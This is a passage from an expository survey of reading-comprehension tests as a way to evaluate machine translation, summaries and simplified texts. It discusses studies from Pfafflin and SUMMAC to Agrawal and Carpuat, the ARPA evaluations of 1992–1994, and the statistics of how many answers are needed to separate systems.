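Pfafflin's engineers each read both kinds of translation, so a strong reader raised both averages. When each person reads only one version, differences between readers affect the comparison. Agrawal and Carpuat compared eleven versions of each passage and gave each of their 112 readers passages in one version only, so each score came from about ten people, who gave 18 answers each. Random assignment prevents systematic bias but does little to reduce chance differences between groups this small. If one reader in ten had clicked at random, that version's score would have dropped by nearly six points, more than the gap between the best of the nine simplification systems and the fifth best. The researchers did check for suspicious answer patterns and completion times.

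The choice of readers can affect scores more than the choice of text. In Berzak and colleagues' experiments, crowd workers answered 81% of the OneStopQA questions correctly with the passage in front of them, and university students in a laboratory answered 95%. Scores from different groups of readers are therefore hard to compare, even when the questions are identical.

Scores from very able readers can also fail to show a difference between two texts. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024) had 18 people with intellectual disabilities and 18 people without, mostly students, read German texts in three versions. The group without disabilities answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. Nobody in that group missed any of 25 of the 48 questions, so those 25 contributed nothing to the comparison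 of versions within that group.

To separate the text from the reader and the question, the researchers used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each person an ability α, each question a difficulty β and each text version a difficulty δ. The probability that a person answers correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where

x = μ + α − β − δ

and μ is a constant. The evaluator estimates all the values together from the pattern of right and wrong answers and then compares the δ's. The model also shows why strong readers are a problem. A reader with x = 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a text that is easier by one unit raises this to 73%. For a reader with x = 2.5, the same improvement raises it from 92% to 97%.

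Berzak and colleagues used a related model that treats both the people and the questions as random samples. This is stricter than averaging over people alone, because it accounts for how different questions could have changed the result.

Passages also differ in difficulty, and a test that uses only an easy one may miss a machine translation's failures on harder text. In *Further Experiments in Language Translation*, Sinaiko and Klare (1972) tested 168 Vietnamese student pilots on three passages of about 500 words from a US Air Force flying manual. Each pilot read one passage in one version: the English original, an expert human translation into Vietnamese, the raw machine output, or the machine output after editing. On the first two passages, comprehension did not differ significantly among the four versions. On the third and most technical, about instrument landing, comprehension of the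 raw machine output was very poor.

Sinaiko and Klare also gave the English passages to 88 American student pilots, who got about 75% of the points on the first passage, 79% on the second and 60% on the third. Without this reference group, it would be hard to tell how much of a low score on the third passage was due to the passage itself. Prior knowledge was a bigger problem, because the Vietnamese pilots had been in training for 3 to 27 weeks and owned copies of the manual, and nobody knew how much of it each had read. The researchers assigned the test booklets at random within each training class, which spread the experienced pilots across the conditions, but they had no group that answered without a text.

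Practice is the last of these influences. Pfafflin could measure it because, with her patterns of human and machine passages, she could sort the results by whether a passage was the reader's first, second, third or fourth of its kind.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: errors | 112 | 95 | 107 | 87 |
| Machine: minutes per passage | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Human: errors | 70 | 63 | 59 | 74 |
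| Human: minutes per passage | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Each error count is out of 328 answers. There is no trend with human translations. With machine translations, errors fell unevenly, by an amount just significant at the 5% level, and reading time dropped by a quarter. By the fourth passage the engineers were reading machine English almost as fast as human English. A test on people who are new to machine translation will therefore underestimate what regular users would get from it. Balancing the order keeps practice from favouring one version. If the aim is to predict how regular users will do, readers should also have some practice passages first.

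### Looking back at the text

Pfafflin ran her second test with 32 engineers and the same materials, but let them look back at a passage while answering. The average rose by 1.4 answers for human translations and by 3.8 for machine translations, which left no significant difference between the two. The baseline-corrected gap shrank from 16 points to 7.

So more than half of the machine's deficit in the first test had to do with what readers could take in and remember from one reading. Readers could find most of the information when they could search the text for it. But the second test had half as many readers, so a real difference was less likely to reach significance, and the result doesn't show that the two kinds of translation were equivalent with the text in hand. Orr and Small's students could also look back, and with at least 120 readers and 189 questions in every field, raw machine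 output was still clearly worse.

Testing readers from memory matches uses where they have to remember the text, such as reading an article to learn about a field. Testing them with the text in hand matches uses such as a mechanic consulting a manual while working. Scores from memory also reflect differences in how well readers remember. Readers who can look back also search the text for answers, and if the text is long they may mostly search instead of reading. Guidroz and colleagues suspected this was happening in a pilot with long texts, so they shortened the texts.

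In their main study, Guidroz and colleagues randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read original texts, simplified versions or both, and to answer either with the text on the screen or without it. Accuracy was up to about 9 points lower without the text, but it was about 4 points higher for the simplified versions in both conditions. In Pfafflin's study, by contrast, looking back helped readers of the worse text much more. Motivation may explain the difference. Pfafflin's engineers had agreed to an experiment and seem to have used the second look to work out garbled sentences. Guidroz and colleagues recruited people on a survey platform, who earn money by finishing, and suspected that many had hurried.

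### Accuracy and time

Readers can slow down and reread a bad text, as Pfafflin's engineers did, so some of the harm appears in their reading time rather than their answers. The National Academies report of the 1960s described unedited machine output as "slow and painful reading" that was nevertheless mostly decipherable, and in Orr and Small's experiment the losses in time were about double the losses in accuracy. An evaluator who reports only the percentage of correct answers omits the extra time readers spent.

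Pfafflin's figures allow a rough estimate of how much readers gained per minute. Readers of the human translations gained about 2.3 correct answers per passage over the no-text baseline in 3.7 minutes of reading, or 0.61 per minute. Readers of the machine translations gained about 1.7 in 4.6 minutes, or 0.37 per minute. The machine translations therefore reached 87% of the human ones' result on raw scores, 76% on corrected scores and about 61% on corrected scores per minute. The last figure leaves out the time readers spent on the questions, which Pfafflin did not report. She recorded no times in the second test, so it is unclear how much rereading went into the extra 3.8 correct answers.

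The time also makes the engineers' low opinion of the machine translations easier to understand. Only one in ten called them adequate in themselves, which seems harsh given a raw score of 69%, but less harsh given 61% of the benefit per minute. The opinions also came from few people, 43 for the machine translations and 16 for the human ones, and those who marked the human translations down mostly complained that the passages were not complete articles.

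Readers' opinions of a translation depend on what else they have seen. In a separate experiment, Pfafflin put 60 sentences from the passages on cards and asked engineers to call each one clear, unclear or meaningless. When the same people judged both human and machine translations, they called 91% of the human sentences clear and 39% of the machine sentences. When separate groups judged each kind, the figures were 77% and 49%, so the gap fell from 52 points to 28 even though the sentences were the same. The clarity judgments were only weakly related to the errors that readers made on the passages, and the relation was not statistically significant. Pfafflin thought such judgments might be more sensitive than her comprehension test, and possibly too sensitive, since they could distinguish between translations that serve a user equally well.

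Readers do not always slow down for a bad text, so reading time alone is no safer a measure than accuracy alone. Sinaiko and Klare's Vietnamese pilots spent 4.1 minutes on the raw machine translations and 4.2 minutes on the human ones, but scored almost 40% lower on comprehension with the machine output. The researchers suspected that the pilots had skimmed it. Some of Säuberli and colleagues' readers with intellectual disabilities went through the text at thousands of words per minute, apparently because they knew that it would appear again with the questions. On average, the readers with intellectual disabilities had higher reading speeds than the students, who understood far more.

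Another approach is to hold accuracy fixed and measure only time. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban and colleagues (2021) made crowd workers resubmit their answers to questions on short news texts until every answer was right. Readers took 174 seconds with the original texts and 143 seconds with versions from the researchers' own simplification program, partly because the program's versions were 13% shorter. After an adjustment for length, simplifications by human editors gave the largest speed-up.

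However, this does not really hold understanding constant. The crowd workers found out after each attempt which answers were wrong, and they needed more than four attempts on average, so they could find some of the correct answers by elimination. Agrawal and Carpuat later ran their accuracy test on the same program with different texts, which it shortened by about half. Readers of the shortened versions answered 20.5% of the questions correctly and marked about 65% as unsupported by the passage, while readers of the originals answered 78% correctly.

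## Testing summaries and simplified texts

When Laban and colleagues' program cut texts by about half, readers could no longer answer most of Agrawal and Carpuat's questions. That is a clear failure for a simplification program, because a simplified text should keep the content of the original. The same scores would be much weaker evidence against a summarizer. A 60-word summary of a 700-word article has to leave out most of the facts, and an omission is a fault only if a good summary would have kept the fact.

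Questions about a translation can cover anything in the source, because a translation should keep everything. For a summary, someone must first decide which facts matter, and that decision can determine which summarizer scores highest.

The other difficulty is that these tests favor long summaries. A longer summary contains more facts and will usually let readers answer more questions, even if its author chose the facts badly, so a complete copy of the document would score best.

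### Deciding what to ask

The following story and the two summaries of it are invented.

> Harwick council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge to cars from June 1, because engineers have found rust in its main supports. Repairs will take 14 months and cost $2.3 million. Pedestrians can still cross. Buses will use the ring road, which adds 12 minutes to the trip to the hospital. Shopkeepers had asked the council to keep one lane open.

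Summary A: "Harwick will close the Mill Street bridge to cars from June 1 because engineers found rust in its main supports. Repairs will take 14 months and cost $2.3 million."

Summary B: "Harwick's Mill Street bridge closes to cars on June 1. Buses will use the ring road, adding 12 minutes to hospital trips. Shopkeepers had wanted one lane kept open."

Both summaries are accurate and 29 words long. One evaluator writes questions with a county budget officer in mind, and another writes them with a resident in mind.

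| Question | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| *Budget officer* | | |
| When does the bridge close? | yes | yes |
| Why is it closing? | yes | no |
| How long will repairs take? | yes | no |
| What will they cost? | yes | no |
| **Score** | **4 of 4** | **1 of 4** |
| *Resident* | | |
| When does the bridge close? | yes | yes |
| How much longer is the bus trip to the hospital? | no | yes |
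| Can people still cross on foot? | no | no |
| What did the shopkeepers want? | no | yes |
| **Score** | **1 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

Both evaluators wrote their questions from the source without looking at the summaries, so both followed the usual rules for writing questions. Pooling the seven different questions puts A ahead by 4 to 3, but this treats the cost of the repairs and the shopkeepers' request as equally important.

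SUMMAC, the US government's 1998 evaluation, dealt with this problem by specifying a user for every summary. In its question-answering task, a system received a document and a topic description and, without seeing the questions, had to summarize the document for an analyst writing a report on that topic. According to Mani and colleagues, the questions covered "obligatory" information, which a document must contain to be relevant to the topic at all. Firmin and Mani report four or five questions per topic in *Automatic Text Summarization in TIPSTER*.

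One topic was illegal entry into sensitive computer networks. Its five questions were about who the hacker was, how the hacker got in, who the target was, what the hacker achieved or wanted, and when the break-ins happened. One document was a news story about a graduate student whose virus had clogged about 6,000 university and military computers. The story also mentions that he was turning down offers for his life story, and a summary could leave that out without losing a point.

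There were three topics with 30 documents each, and one evaluator handled each topic. Eight of SUMMAC's sixteen systems took part. The evaluator compared each summary with the passages that answered the questions in the source, and gave one of three marks per question:

- **Correct:** the summary contains the passage, with enough context to make sense of it.
- **Partially correct:** the summary contains the passage but not enough context.
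- **Missing:** the summary lacks the passage, or gives it with no context or misleading context.

Let n₁ be the number of correct answers, n₂ the number of partially correct ones, and n₃ the number of questions that the source document answers. SUMMAC calculated a strict score, n₁/n₃, and a lenient score, (n₁ + 0.5n₂)/n₃. The main score was their average, (n₁ + 0.25n₂)/n₃, so a partially correct answer earned a quarter of a point. If a document answers all five questions, and a summary has three correct answers, one partial and one missing, its strict score is 60%, its lenient score 70% and its average 65%. Because n₃ excludes questions that the document doesn't answer, a summary isn't penalized for gaps in its source.

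One evaluator did all the work on each topic, so the results for that topic depended on one person's judgment. As a check, the evaluators also marked part of each other's material, and their scores were very similar, with one exception. That check covers the marking but not the choice of questions. The method also needs a topic, so it provides no way to decide which information is obligatory in a general-purpose summary with no particular user.

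### Length

SUMMAC did not control summary length in this task. According to Firmin and Mani, it used only each system's "best" summaries, which could be as long as the developers liked. The longest summaries, at 35–40% of the length of the source, scored highest. The systems that led on two of the three topics, one from Carnegie Group and Carnegie Mellon and one from Cornell and SabIR Research, had also been the most accurate in the task of judging whether documents were relevant, where their summaries averaged 25% and 30% of the source. Mani and colleagues plotted scores against length, so readers can compare systems whose summaries were about equally long, but the plot can't show how a system would have done at another length.

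The program that scored summaries by their overlap with the answer key came from the Cornell and SabIR team, which was itself a competitor. Its close agreement with the human evaluators is less surprising given that nearly all summarizers in 1998 copied passages from the source. An answer was usually in the summary word for word or missing, and a program can check that about as well as a person can. NIST thought SUMMAC's methods would also interest developers of other language technologies with many acceptable outputs, but the more freely a system rewrites its source, the less word overlap shows about whether the answer is there.

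Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992), in *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, found that people who read condensed passages did no worse on comprehension questions than people who read the full passages. They used four passages from sample papers for the GMAT, the American business school entrance exam, with eight five-option questions on each. Readers got the full passage, a human-written abstract, one of three extracts made by a program, or only the questions. Morris and colleagues concluded that a relatively simple program could produce extracts as informative as the original.

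That is a strong conclusion to draw from a failure to find a difference, especially with 32 questions. People can answer some exam questions without the passage, as Powers and Wilson accept for the SAT, and shortening the passage would not lower scores on those questions. The questions-only group was there to detect this. The closer its score was to the other groups' scores, the less the experiment shows about the extracts.

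Readers sometimes do better with a summary than with the full text. Reder and Anderson (1980), in *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, compared chapters from college textbooks with summaries of their main points. Readers of the summaries did consistently better after 20 minutes, a week, and 6 to 12 months, both on questions taken directly from the text and on questions that required them to combine facts. The questions must have been about points that the summaries included, or their readers couldn't have done better. Still, this suggests that longer texts mainly help readers who can look things up, and that readers who have to rely on memory may do better with a shorter text.

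The simplest way to control length is to make the candidate texts equally long. Clarke and Lapata (2007) did roughly this in *Modelling Compression with Discourse Constraints*, which compared two programs that shorten a document by deleting words from its sentences. Their own program identified the people and things that link one sentence to the next and avoided deleting mentions of them. The other program was Ryan McDonald's.

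In a later version of the experiment, the researchers added one of their earlier programs, which treated each sentence separately. They adjusted their own two programs so that all three kept about 60% of the words. Two annotators independently wrote up to ten factual questions per document, then compared and revised them until they agreed. The researchers discarded documents with ambiguous questions or too few agreed ones, which left six documents with five to eight questions each. The 116 volunteer readers saw only shortened versions, which they could consult while answering. The website locked each answer once a reader confirmed it, because later questions could give away earlier answers.

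| Version | Words kept (whole test set) | Questions answered correctly | Readability, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's program | 60% | 51% | 2.5 |
| Sentence-by-sentence program | 62% | 52% | 2.8 |
| Whole-document program | 61% | 71% | 3.1 |
| Human editors | 70% | 85% | 5.4 |

Length can't explain the whole-document program's 19-point lead over the sentence-by-sentence program, but it might explain part of the human editors' lead, because they kept more words than any program. Nobody read the full documents, so it is unclear whether 85% is close to the best possible score.

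The choice of questions probably helped the winning program. The annotators mostly asked who, what, where, when and how, questions whose answers are often the names and nouns that the program was designed to preserve. Questions about why an event happened might have produced a smaller gap. The result is still meaningful, since a document should make clear who did what, but the 19-point gap is an estimate for one type of question.

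### Questions from a human summary

Another way to decide what matters is to ask only about what a human-written summary of the document contains. Pu and colleagues wrote one set of questions this way and another from the full articles, so their experiment shows how much the choice of source matters.

The study used 100 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Every article came in ten versions: the full text, the human summary published with it, and summaries of similar length by eight programs. There were two sets of questions, one written from the human summaries and the other from the full articles, each with four questions per article. Ten students answered the first set, and ten others answered the second. Each student saw only one version of each article and an equal number of texts from every source. The website blocked students from searching the text or copying from it.

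For some of the versions, the table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the key. BRIO and BART are models trained on news summaries of this kind. GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, had no special training for the task. LexRank copies the sentences that have most in common with the rest of the article.

| Version | Questions from human summaries | Questions from articles |
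|---|---|---|
| Full article | 32.3% | 50.5% |
| Human summary | 54.0% | 27.3% |
| BRIO | 23.5% | 30.8% |
| BART | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3 | 15.8% | 19.8% |
| LexRank | 9.0% | 15.0% |

The human summaries scored more than twice as high as any program's on questions written from those human summaries, but slightly lower than BRIO's on questions written from the articles (27.3% against 30.8%). With 400 answers per version, that small difference could easily be chance, but the disappearance of a 30-point lead could not. On the first question set, a program earned credit only for including the facts the human summarizer had chosen, even if its own choices were equally sensible.

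Readers of the full articles also scored badly on that first set, even though human summaries normally draw on the article. Part of the reason is probably that the answer key followed the summary's phrasing, so a student who found the right fact in the article could still give an answer that didn't match the key exactly. On a looser score that gives credit for shared words, the article readers got 51% and the readers of the human summaries 75%. The article readers also had to find the answer in a much longer text, and took about three times as long.

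Pu and colleagues concluded that the choice between the two sets made little difference to how systems compared, because the systems' scores on the two were highly correlated (above 0.8). The broad order was indeed similar, with LexRank last on both sets. But BART went from first among the eight programs to fifth, so an evaluator looking for the best program would have chosen a different one depending on the set.

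The summaries also compare better with the full articles when reading time is counted. On questions written from the articles, readers of the human summaries got about 37% more exact answers per minute than readers of the full articles. That matters to someone who wants a general idea of many articles, but a reader who needs one particular fact gains nothing from a summary that doesn't contain it.

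Summaries did much better on the study's other tasks, which required an overall judgment. In one, students chose subject tags for *New York Times* articles from a list of 11. They were 88% accurate and took 73 seconds with the full article, compared with 91% and 34 seconds with the human summary. Across all nine kinds of summary, they averaged 89% accuracy in about 30 seconds. Students tended to give long articles too many tags, possibly because of the extra detail.

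In the other task, students rated how similar two news articles were on a scale of 1 to 4. When they read human summaries instead of the articles, their average squared error fell from 0.91 to 0.77 and they took about half the time. Pu and colleagues say that people performed better with summaries on both tasks, but for similarity only four of the nine kinds of summary led to lower error than the articles. The average error over all nine was 1.02, worse than with the articles. A safer conclusion is that summaries roughly match full articles for this kind of judgment and save a lot of time.

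Of the eight programs' summaries, GPT-3's were narrowly the best for choosing tags and the second worst for answering questions. Pu and colleagues noticed that they were more general than those of the models trained on news summaries, with fewer dates, places and numbers. Such a summary will lose marks on a test made of factual questions. Whether it should lose them depends on whether the reader needs the details or only needs to know what the article is about.

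### Simplified texts

Simplification changes a text's wording but should mostly preserve its content, so it is closer to translation than to summarizing. In practice, human editors also cut material. The simplified paragraphs in Agrawal and Carpuat's study averaged 118 words, compared with 137 in the originals.

A comprehension test of simplified text can measure whether the text became easier for its intended readers or whether it kept its content. Researchers who studied simplification by human writers mostly wanted to know whether the text had become easier. In one such experiment, which Agrawal and Carpuat describe, 483 Japanese students of English did better with simplified or expanded texts than with the originals. Those researchers could assume that the simplified texts were accurate. Researchers testing a program's output can't, because a learner's wrong answer may mean either that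 the passage is still too hard or that the program deleted the answer. An earlier test of automatic simplification with non-native readers found no significant differences, and its creators noted that deleted content could have made some questions impossible to answer.

Agrawal and Carpuat avoided the problem by recruiting native speakers of English, who should have little trouble with the originals. These readers scored nearly the same on the original paragraphs and the human simplifications, as one would expect. But the test does not measure whether the programs made the texts easier for people who need help.

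The material was the first two paragraphs of 30 *Guardian* articles, with three OneStopQA questions on each paragraph. OneStopQA includes only questions that readers can answer from all three versions of a text, the original and two human simplifications, so the questions cover only facts that the human editors kept. For example, one paragraph is about drones that could inspect "pipelines, telephone lines, bridges and so on." The simplified version drops the pipelines, and the correct answer to the question about what the drones will examine mentions only bridges and telephone lines.

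This is a reasonable way to choose questions, since a fact that an editor cut was probably not essential. But a program can lose points for its deletions, while the human simplification can't. Human summaries had the same advantage on questions written from them, although it is much smaller here because the editors cut so little.

The table includes the share of questions that readers marked as unsupported by the passage, calculated from the published shares of the other answers.

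| Version | Average words | Correct | Marked unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 137 | 78.3% | 12% |
| Human simplification | 118 | 77.2% | 14% |
| MUSS, trained on paired texts | 127 | 76.1% | 14% |
| ControlT5 | 135 | 74.4% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 123 | 74.4% | 15% |
| MUSS, trained without paired texts | 125 | 73.3% | 16% |
| Four versions written for a US school grade | 124–135 | 67.8–70.6% | 17–20% |
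| Laban and colleagues' program | 74 | 20.5% | 64% |

MUSS and ControlT5 are simplification programs built on language models pretrained on large amounts of general text. The four versions for a school grade came from two programs that did not use pretraining.

Agrawal and Carpuat conclude that even the best program leaves at least 14% of the questions unanswerable. Like a raw comprehension score, this figure needs a baseline, because readers marked 12% of the questions unanswerable even with the original paragraph. Beyond that 12%, eight of the nine program versions made another 2 to 8% of the questions unanswerable, and Laban and colleagues' program made about another 52% unanswerable. The best program did as well as the human editors.

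The researchers also separately analyzed the questions that had been answerable with both human-written versions. Depending on the program, 8 to 47% of these became unanswerable. These figures are probably too high. Most questions had only one reader per version, and when a second person answered some of them, agreement on the answers was only moderate (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A second reader of the original paragraphs would presumably also have marked some of these questions as unsupported.

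Deletion is the most likely reason answers disappeared. When all the main words of the correct answer appeared in the passage, readers got the question right 93% of the time. Otherwise, word overlap was a poor predictor. A rule based on it caught about two thirds of the questions that readers marked as unsupported, but it also flagged about 40% of the other questions. A program can keep an answer's words but lose the connection between them, or preserve its meaning while replacing every word.

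Simplification can also lead readers to misunderstand a text. Readers of the originals chose the plausible misreading among the OneStopQA options 6% of the time, while readers of three of the four school-grade versions chose it 10 or 11% of the time. Readers of ChatGPT's versions chose it 9% of the time, although ChatGPT deleted little. A misreading is arguably worse than a gap, because a reader who finds nothing about a subject can look elsewhere, while one who misunderstands has no reason to. Counting only correct answers does not distinguish misreadings from gaps.

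Agrawal and Carpuat also replaced the human readers with UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and gave it the same passages and questions. Its scores ranked the systems in much the same order as the readers' scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to 0.74 without Laban and colleagues' system, which was so bad that almost any measure would rank it last. The model had trouble distinguishing systems with similar scores. It also did better on the human simplifications than on the originals, while the human readers did about equally well on both. Some of its score therefore seems to depend on how easy the wording was for the model, which is a problem in a test meant to measure whether the content survived.

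## How well scores separate one system from another

An evaluator usually wants to know which of several systems is best, and the systems are often close, as most of the simplification programs in Agrawal and Carpuat's experiment were. A measure's sensitivity is how well it separates systems relative to the noise in its scores. The best evidence on the sensitivity of comprehension tests comes from the machine translation evaluations that the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, also called DARPA) ran from 1992 to 1994.

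### Translating out and back

ARPA was funding three research systems that differed in method and source language. IBM's Candide translated French using statistics from a large collection of parallel texts. Pangloss, from three universities, translated Spanish using linguistic rules and stored knowledge. Lingstat, from Dragon Systems, helped an English speaker work out the meaning of Japanese. Doddington (1992) explained in *The DARPA Methodology* that the agency needed "sensitive diagnostics" of the algorithms, at a cost that would not cripple the research.

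Scores for translations from French and Japanese are hard to compare if the articles are different, because one set may be easier. To avoid this, Baker, Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Machine Translation Evaluation Methodology*, planned to have expert translators put the same English news articles about company mergers into French, Spanish and Japanese. The systems would translate them back into English, and readers could then answer the same questions about every system's output. Each article would have four to six questions with five options, the last being "none of the above".

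The test described in *The DARPA Methodology* (White, 1992) used 12 *Wall Street Journal* articles, each in 12 English versions: the original, three human back-translations, and eight produced by machines or by people working with machines. Each of 12 readers read every article once and every kind of version once. Readers of the original English made 13 errors in 12 readings. If the articles had four to six questions each, as planned, that is an error rate of 18 to 27% on untranslated text.

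In the discussion after White's talk (Hovy, Lange and Mandel, 1992), Jack Benoit of MITRE, a research organization, pointed out that a reader who can't make sense of a passage may find its meaning in the answer options. White replied that this was hard to factor out with so few readers, and that the test's developer also thought people could guess some answers from the articles' titles. Muriel Vasconcellos of the Pan American Health Organization questioned the use of back-translation at all.

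ARPA's evaluators soon gave up back-translation. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, explain that even a professional translator may change the content of a text, so they couldn't tell whether a score reflected the system or the translator who had prepared its input. Suppose an article says that a company may sell a division, and the translator writes in French that it intends to. A system that translates the French perfectly will still mislead its readers, and the error will count against the system.

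This problem is worst for comparisons between languages, which the test was designed for. Two systems that translate from French start from the same French text, so the translator's changes affect both. But a French system and a Japanese system start from texts by different translators, so a difference in their scores could come from the translators, the systems or both.

The evaluators kept the comprehension test but applied it to articles originally written in French, Spanish or Japanese, and wrote the questions from expert English translations. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, report that the 1992 results were similar to those of a panel of professional translators, but they thought a comprehension test gave "unique insight" into a system's performance. By August 1994 the evaluators were calling this test "informativeness". They replaced the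 panel with ratings by English speakers, who judged adequacy fragment by fragment against an expert translation, and fluency sentence by sentence.

### The tests of 1993 and January 1994

*Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) gives 11 comprehension scores from 1993 for translations by machines or by people working with them. All 11 are multiples of 1/48, so each probably came from 48 answers. If so, the commercial system Systran beat Candide in French by four answers, 0.813 to 0.729.

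The January 1994 evaluation was larger, with 20 passages in each source language, half financial news and half general news. Sixteen machine systems took part, 13 of them already in regular use. Their output, together with human and machine-assisted versions, came to 500 translations. Thirty evaluators each spent a day answering six questions per passage on about 16 of these translations and two expert ones, then rating the same 16 for fluency and adequacy.

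One reader answered six questions about each translation, and the passage score was the fraction answered correctly. A system's score was the average over 20 passages, or 120 answers. The evaluators rescaled fluency and adequacy ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the fully automatic systems.

| Source language | Comprehension | Adequacy | Fluency |
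|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.684–0.851 | 0.548–0.786 | 0.339–0.554 |
| Spanish | 0.570–0.798 | 0.377–0.719 | 0.176–0.520 |
| Japanese | 0.386–0.509 | 0.147–0.223 | 0.114–0.211 |

In Spanish, one system came first and another came last on all three measures. In Japanese, Lingstat had the highest comprehension score but the lowest adequacy and fluency scores, while Systran had the lowest comprehension score but tied for the highest on adequacy. Chance is a simpler explanation for Lingstat's 12-point comprehension lead on 120 answers than a real difference in understanding, though a real difference is possible.

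The French results support the same conclusion. Systran led Candide by 8 points in 1993 but trailed it by 10 in January 1994, even though White and colleagues report that Systran's developers had improved it substantially in between.

### The F-ratio

The evaluators measured sensitivity with a statistic called the F-ratio:

F = (variance of the system means) / (mean of the system variances)

The F-ratio is the variance of the systems' average scores divided by the variance of each system's scores from passage to passage. Suppose three systems average 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, so the variance of the averages is 0.0025. If the passage scores within each system have a variance of 0.03, the F-ratio is about 0.08. If they have a variance of 0.005, the F-ratio is 0.5, although the systems' averages are the same.

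In January 1994 the F-ratio was 0.756 for comprehension, 4.892 for adequacy and 7.466 for fluency. These figures are rough. The comprehension figure covers only the research systems' outputs, while White and colleagues call the others totals. Their 1993 figure for adequacy, 3.664, also disagrees with the 6.696 that White and O'Connell had published. Still, the adequacy and fluency ratios are six to ten times the comprehension ratio, which is too large a gap for these inconsistencies to explain.

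The main cause was probably the small number of questions. With six questions, a passage's score can take only seven values and varies a lot by chance. If a reader has a 75% chance of getting each question right, the variance of the score is 0.75 × 0.25 / 6 = 0.031, even if every passage is equally well translated. With that much noise, the system averages would need a standard deviation of 0.39 to match adequacy's F-ratio, with some systems near 0 and others near 1. A passage's adequacy score averaged about 30 ratings and its fluency score about 17, so more of the chance variation cancelled out.

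The answers were also a coarse measure. A reader who almost understood a sentence and one who got nothing from it both score zero on the question, while an adequacy judge could give the sentence a 3 in the first case and a 1 in the second.

The systems' averages spanned 17 points on comprehension and 24 on adequacy in French, and 23 and 34 in Spanish. Variance grows with the square of the spread, so the narrower range on comprehension would cut its F-ratio roughly in half. The rest of the gap in F-ratios, about a factor of three, would then come from noise.

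The range is narrower partly because readers repair bad text. White (2001), in *Predicting Intelligibility from Fidelity in MT Evaluation*, compared adequacy and fluency for all the August 1994 translations and suggested that people can nearly always get some information out of quite unintelligible text. A fluency judge marks such a sentence down, but a reader who works out its meaning gets full credit on the comprehension test.

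Prior knowledge narrows the range too, since questions that readers can answer without the text do little to separate the systems.

### How many answers it takes

Suppose readers of one system's translations answer 78% of questions correctly in the long run, and readers of another's answer 75%. The number of answers an evaluator needs for each system is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

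p₁ and p₂ are the two long-run scores. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, in which two equally good systems will seem to differ in 5% of experiments. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.1716 + 0.1875) / 0.0009, or roughly 3,100 answers per system.

ARPA's evaluators collected 120 answers per system in January 1994 and 600 in August. The table, calculated with the same formula, shows what differences between systems they could detect with each number of answers.

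| Answers per system | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting 78% against 75% | Chance that the better system scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 15 points | 9% | 29% |
| 600 | 7 points | 23% | 11% |
| 3,100 | 3 points | 80% | under 1% |

By this calculation, the January gaps between the best and worst systems in French and Spanish were statistically significant, but the 12-point gap in Japanese and Candide's 10-point lead over Systran were not.

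The calculation assumes that answers are independent, both within each system and between the two. In practice they are not, which can make the required number smaller or larger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through both effects for tests of language models, and the same statistics apply to human readers.

An evaluator needs fewer answers if readers of both systems' translations get the same questions. A question that is hard with one translation tends to be hard with the other, so comparing the systems question by question removes much of the variation in difficulty. If success on the same question has a correlation of 0.3 between the two systems, the number of answers needed falls by 30%, to about 2,200 per system.

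Asking several questions about one passage increases the number of answers needed, because a reader who misunderstands the passage may get every question wrong. In January, the six answers on each translation also came from the same person. With a correlation of 0.1 among the six, the evaluator needs about 4,700 answers instead of 3,100. In the worst case, a reader always gets all six right or all six wrong, so the six count as one answer and the evaluator needs six times the 3,100. Miller measured this effect on two reading-comprehension tests for language models. On one test, the true standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an average score, was 1.1 times the estimate that treats answers as independent. On the other, it was 3 times that estimate.

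Evaluators therefore gain more from adding passages and readers than from adding questions to the passages they already have.

### What the August 1994 data showed

The January test showed that the reader, the text, the subject area and the order of the passages all affected the scores. The August test used 100 general news articles per language. Every evaluator's booklet included output from every system. Evaluators also saw different texts for each of the three measures, so that an impression from one would not carry over to the next. Each article had six questions, each with six options, including "none of the above" and "cannot be determined."

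*Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, a NIST report on word-overlap scores, gives F-ratios for these data.

| Source language | Informativeness | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 36.1 | 86.7 | 82.4 |
| Spanish | 34.3 | 62.5 | 61.5 |
| Japanese | 2.8 | 8.4 | 14.2 |

These numbers are not comparable with January's. With the January formula, an informativeness ratio of 36 would be practically impossible for scores between 0 and 1. The report probably used the textbook version, which also multiplies by the number of documents. In that version, a value near 1 means that the systems differ no more than expected by chance. For four systems with 100 documents each, anything above about 2.6 is significant at the 5% level.

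Informativeness was the least sensitive measure in all three languages, but with 600 answers per system it still showed, beyond reasonable doubt, differences among the French systems and among the Spanish systems. In Japanese, where the systems were very similar in quality, the differences only just reached statistical significance.

Adequacy ratings separated the systems better than comprehension answers did, in large part because there were more of them. Each system received about 3,000 adequacy ratings, five times the number of comprehension answers, but in French and Spanish the F-ratio for adequacy was only about twice that for comprehension. It is unclear whether asking 30 questions per article would have closed the gap, because answers about the same article partly measure the same thing.

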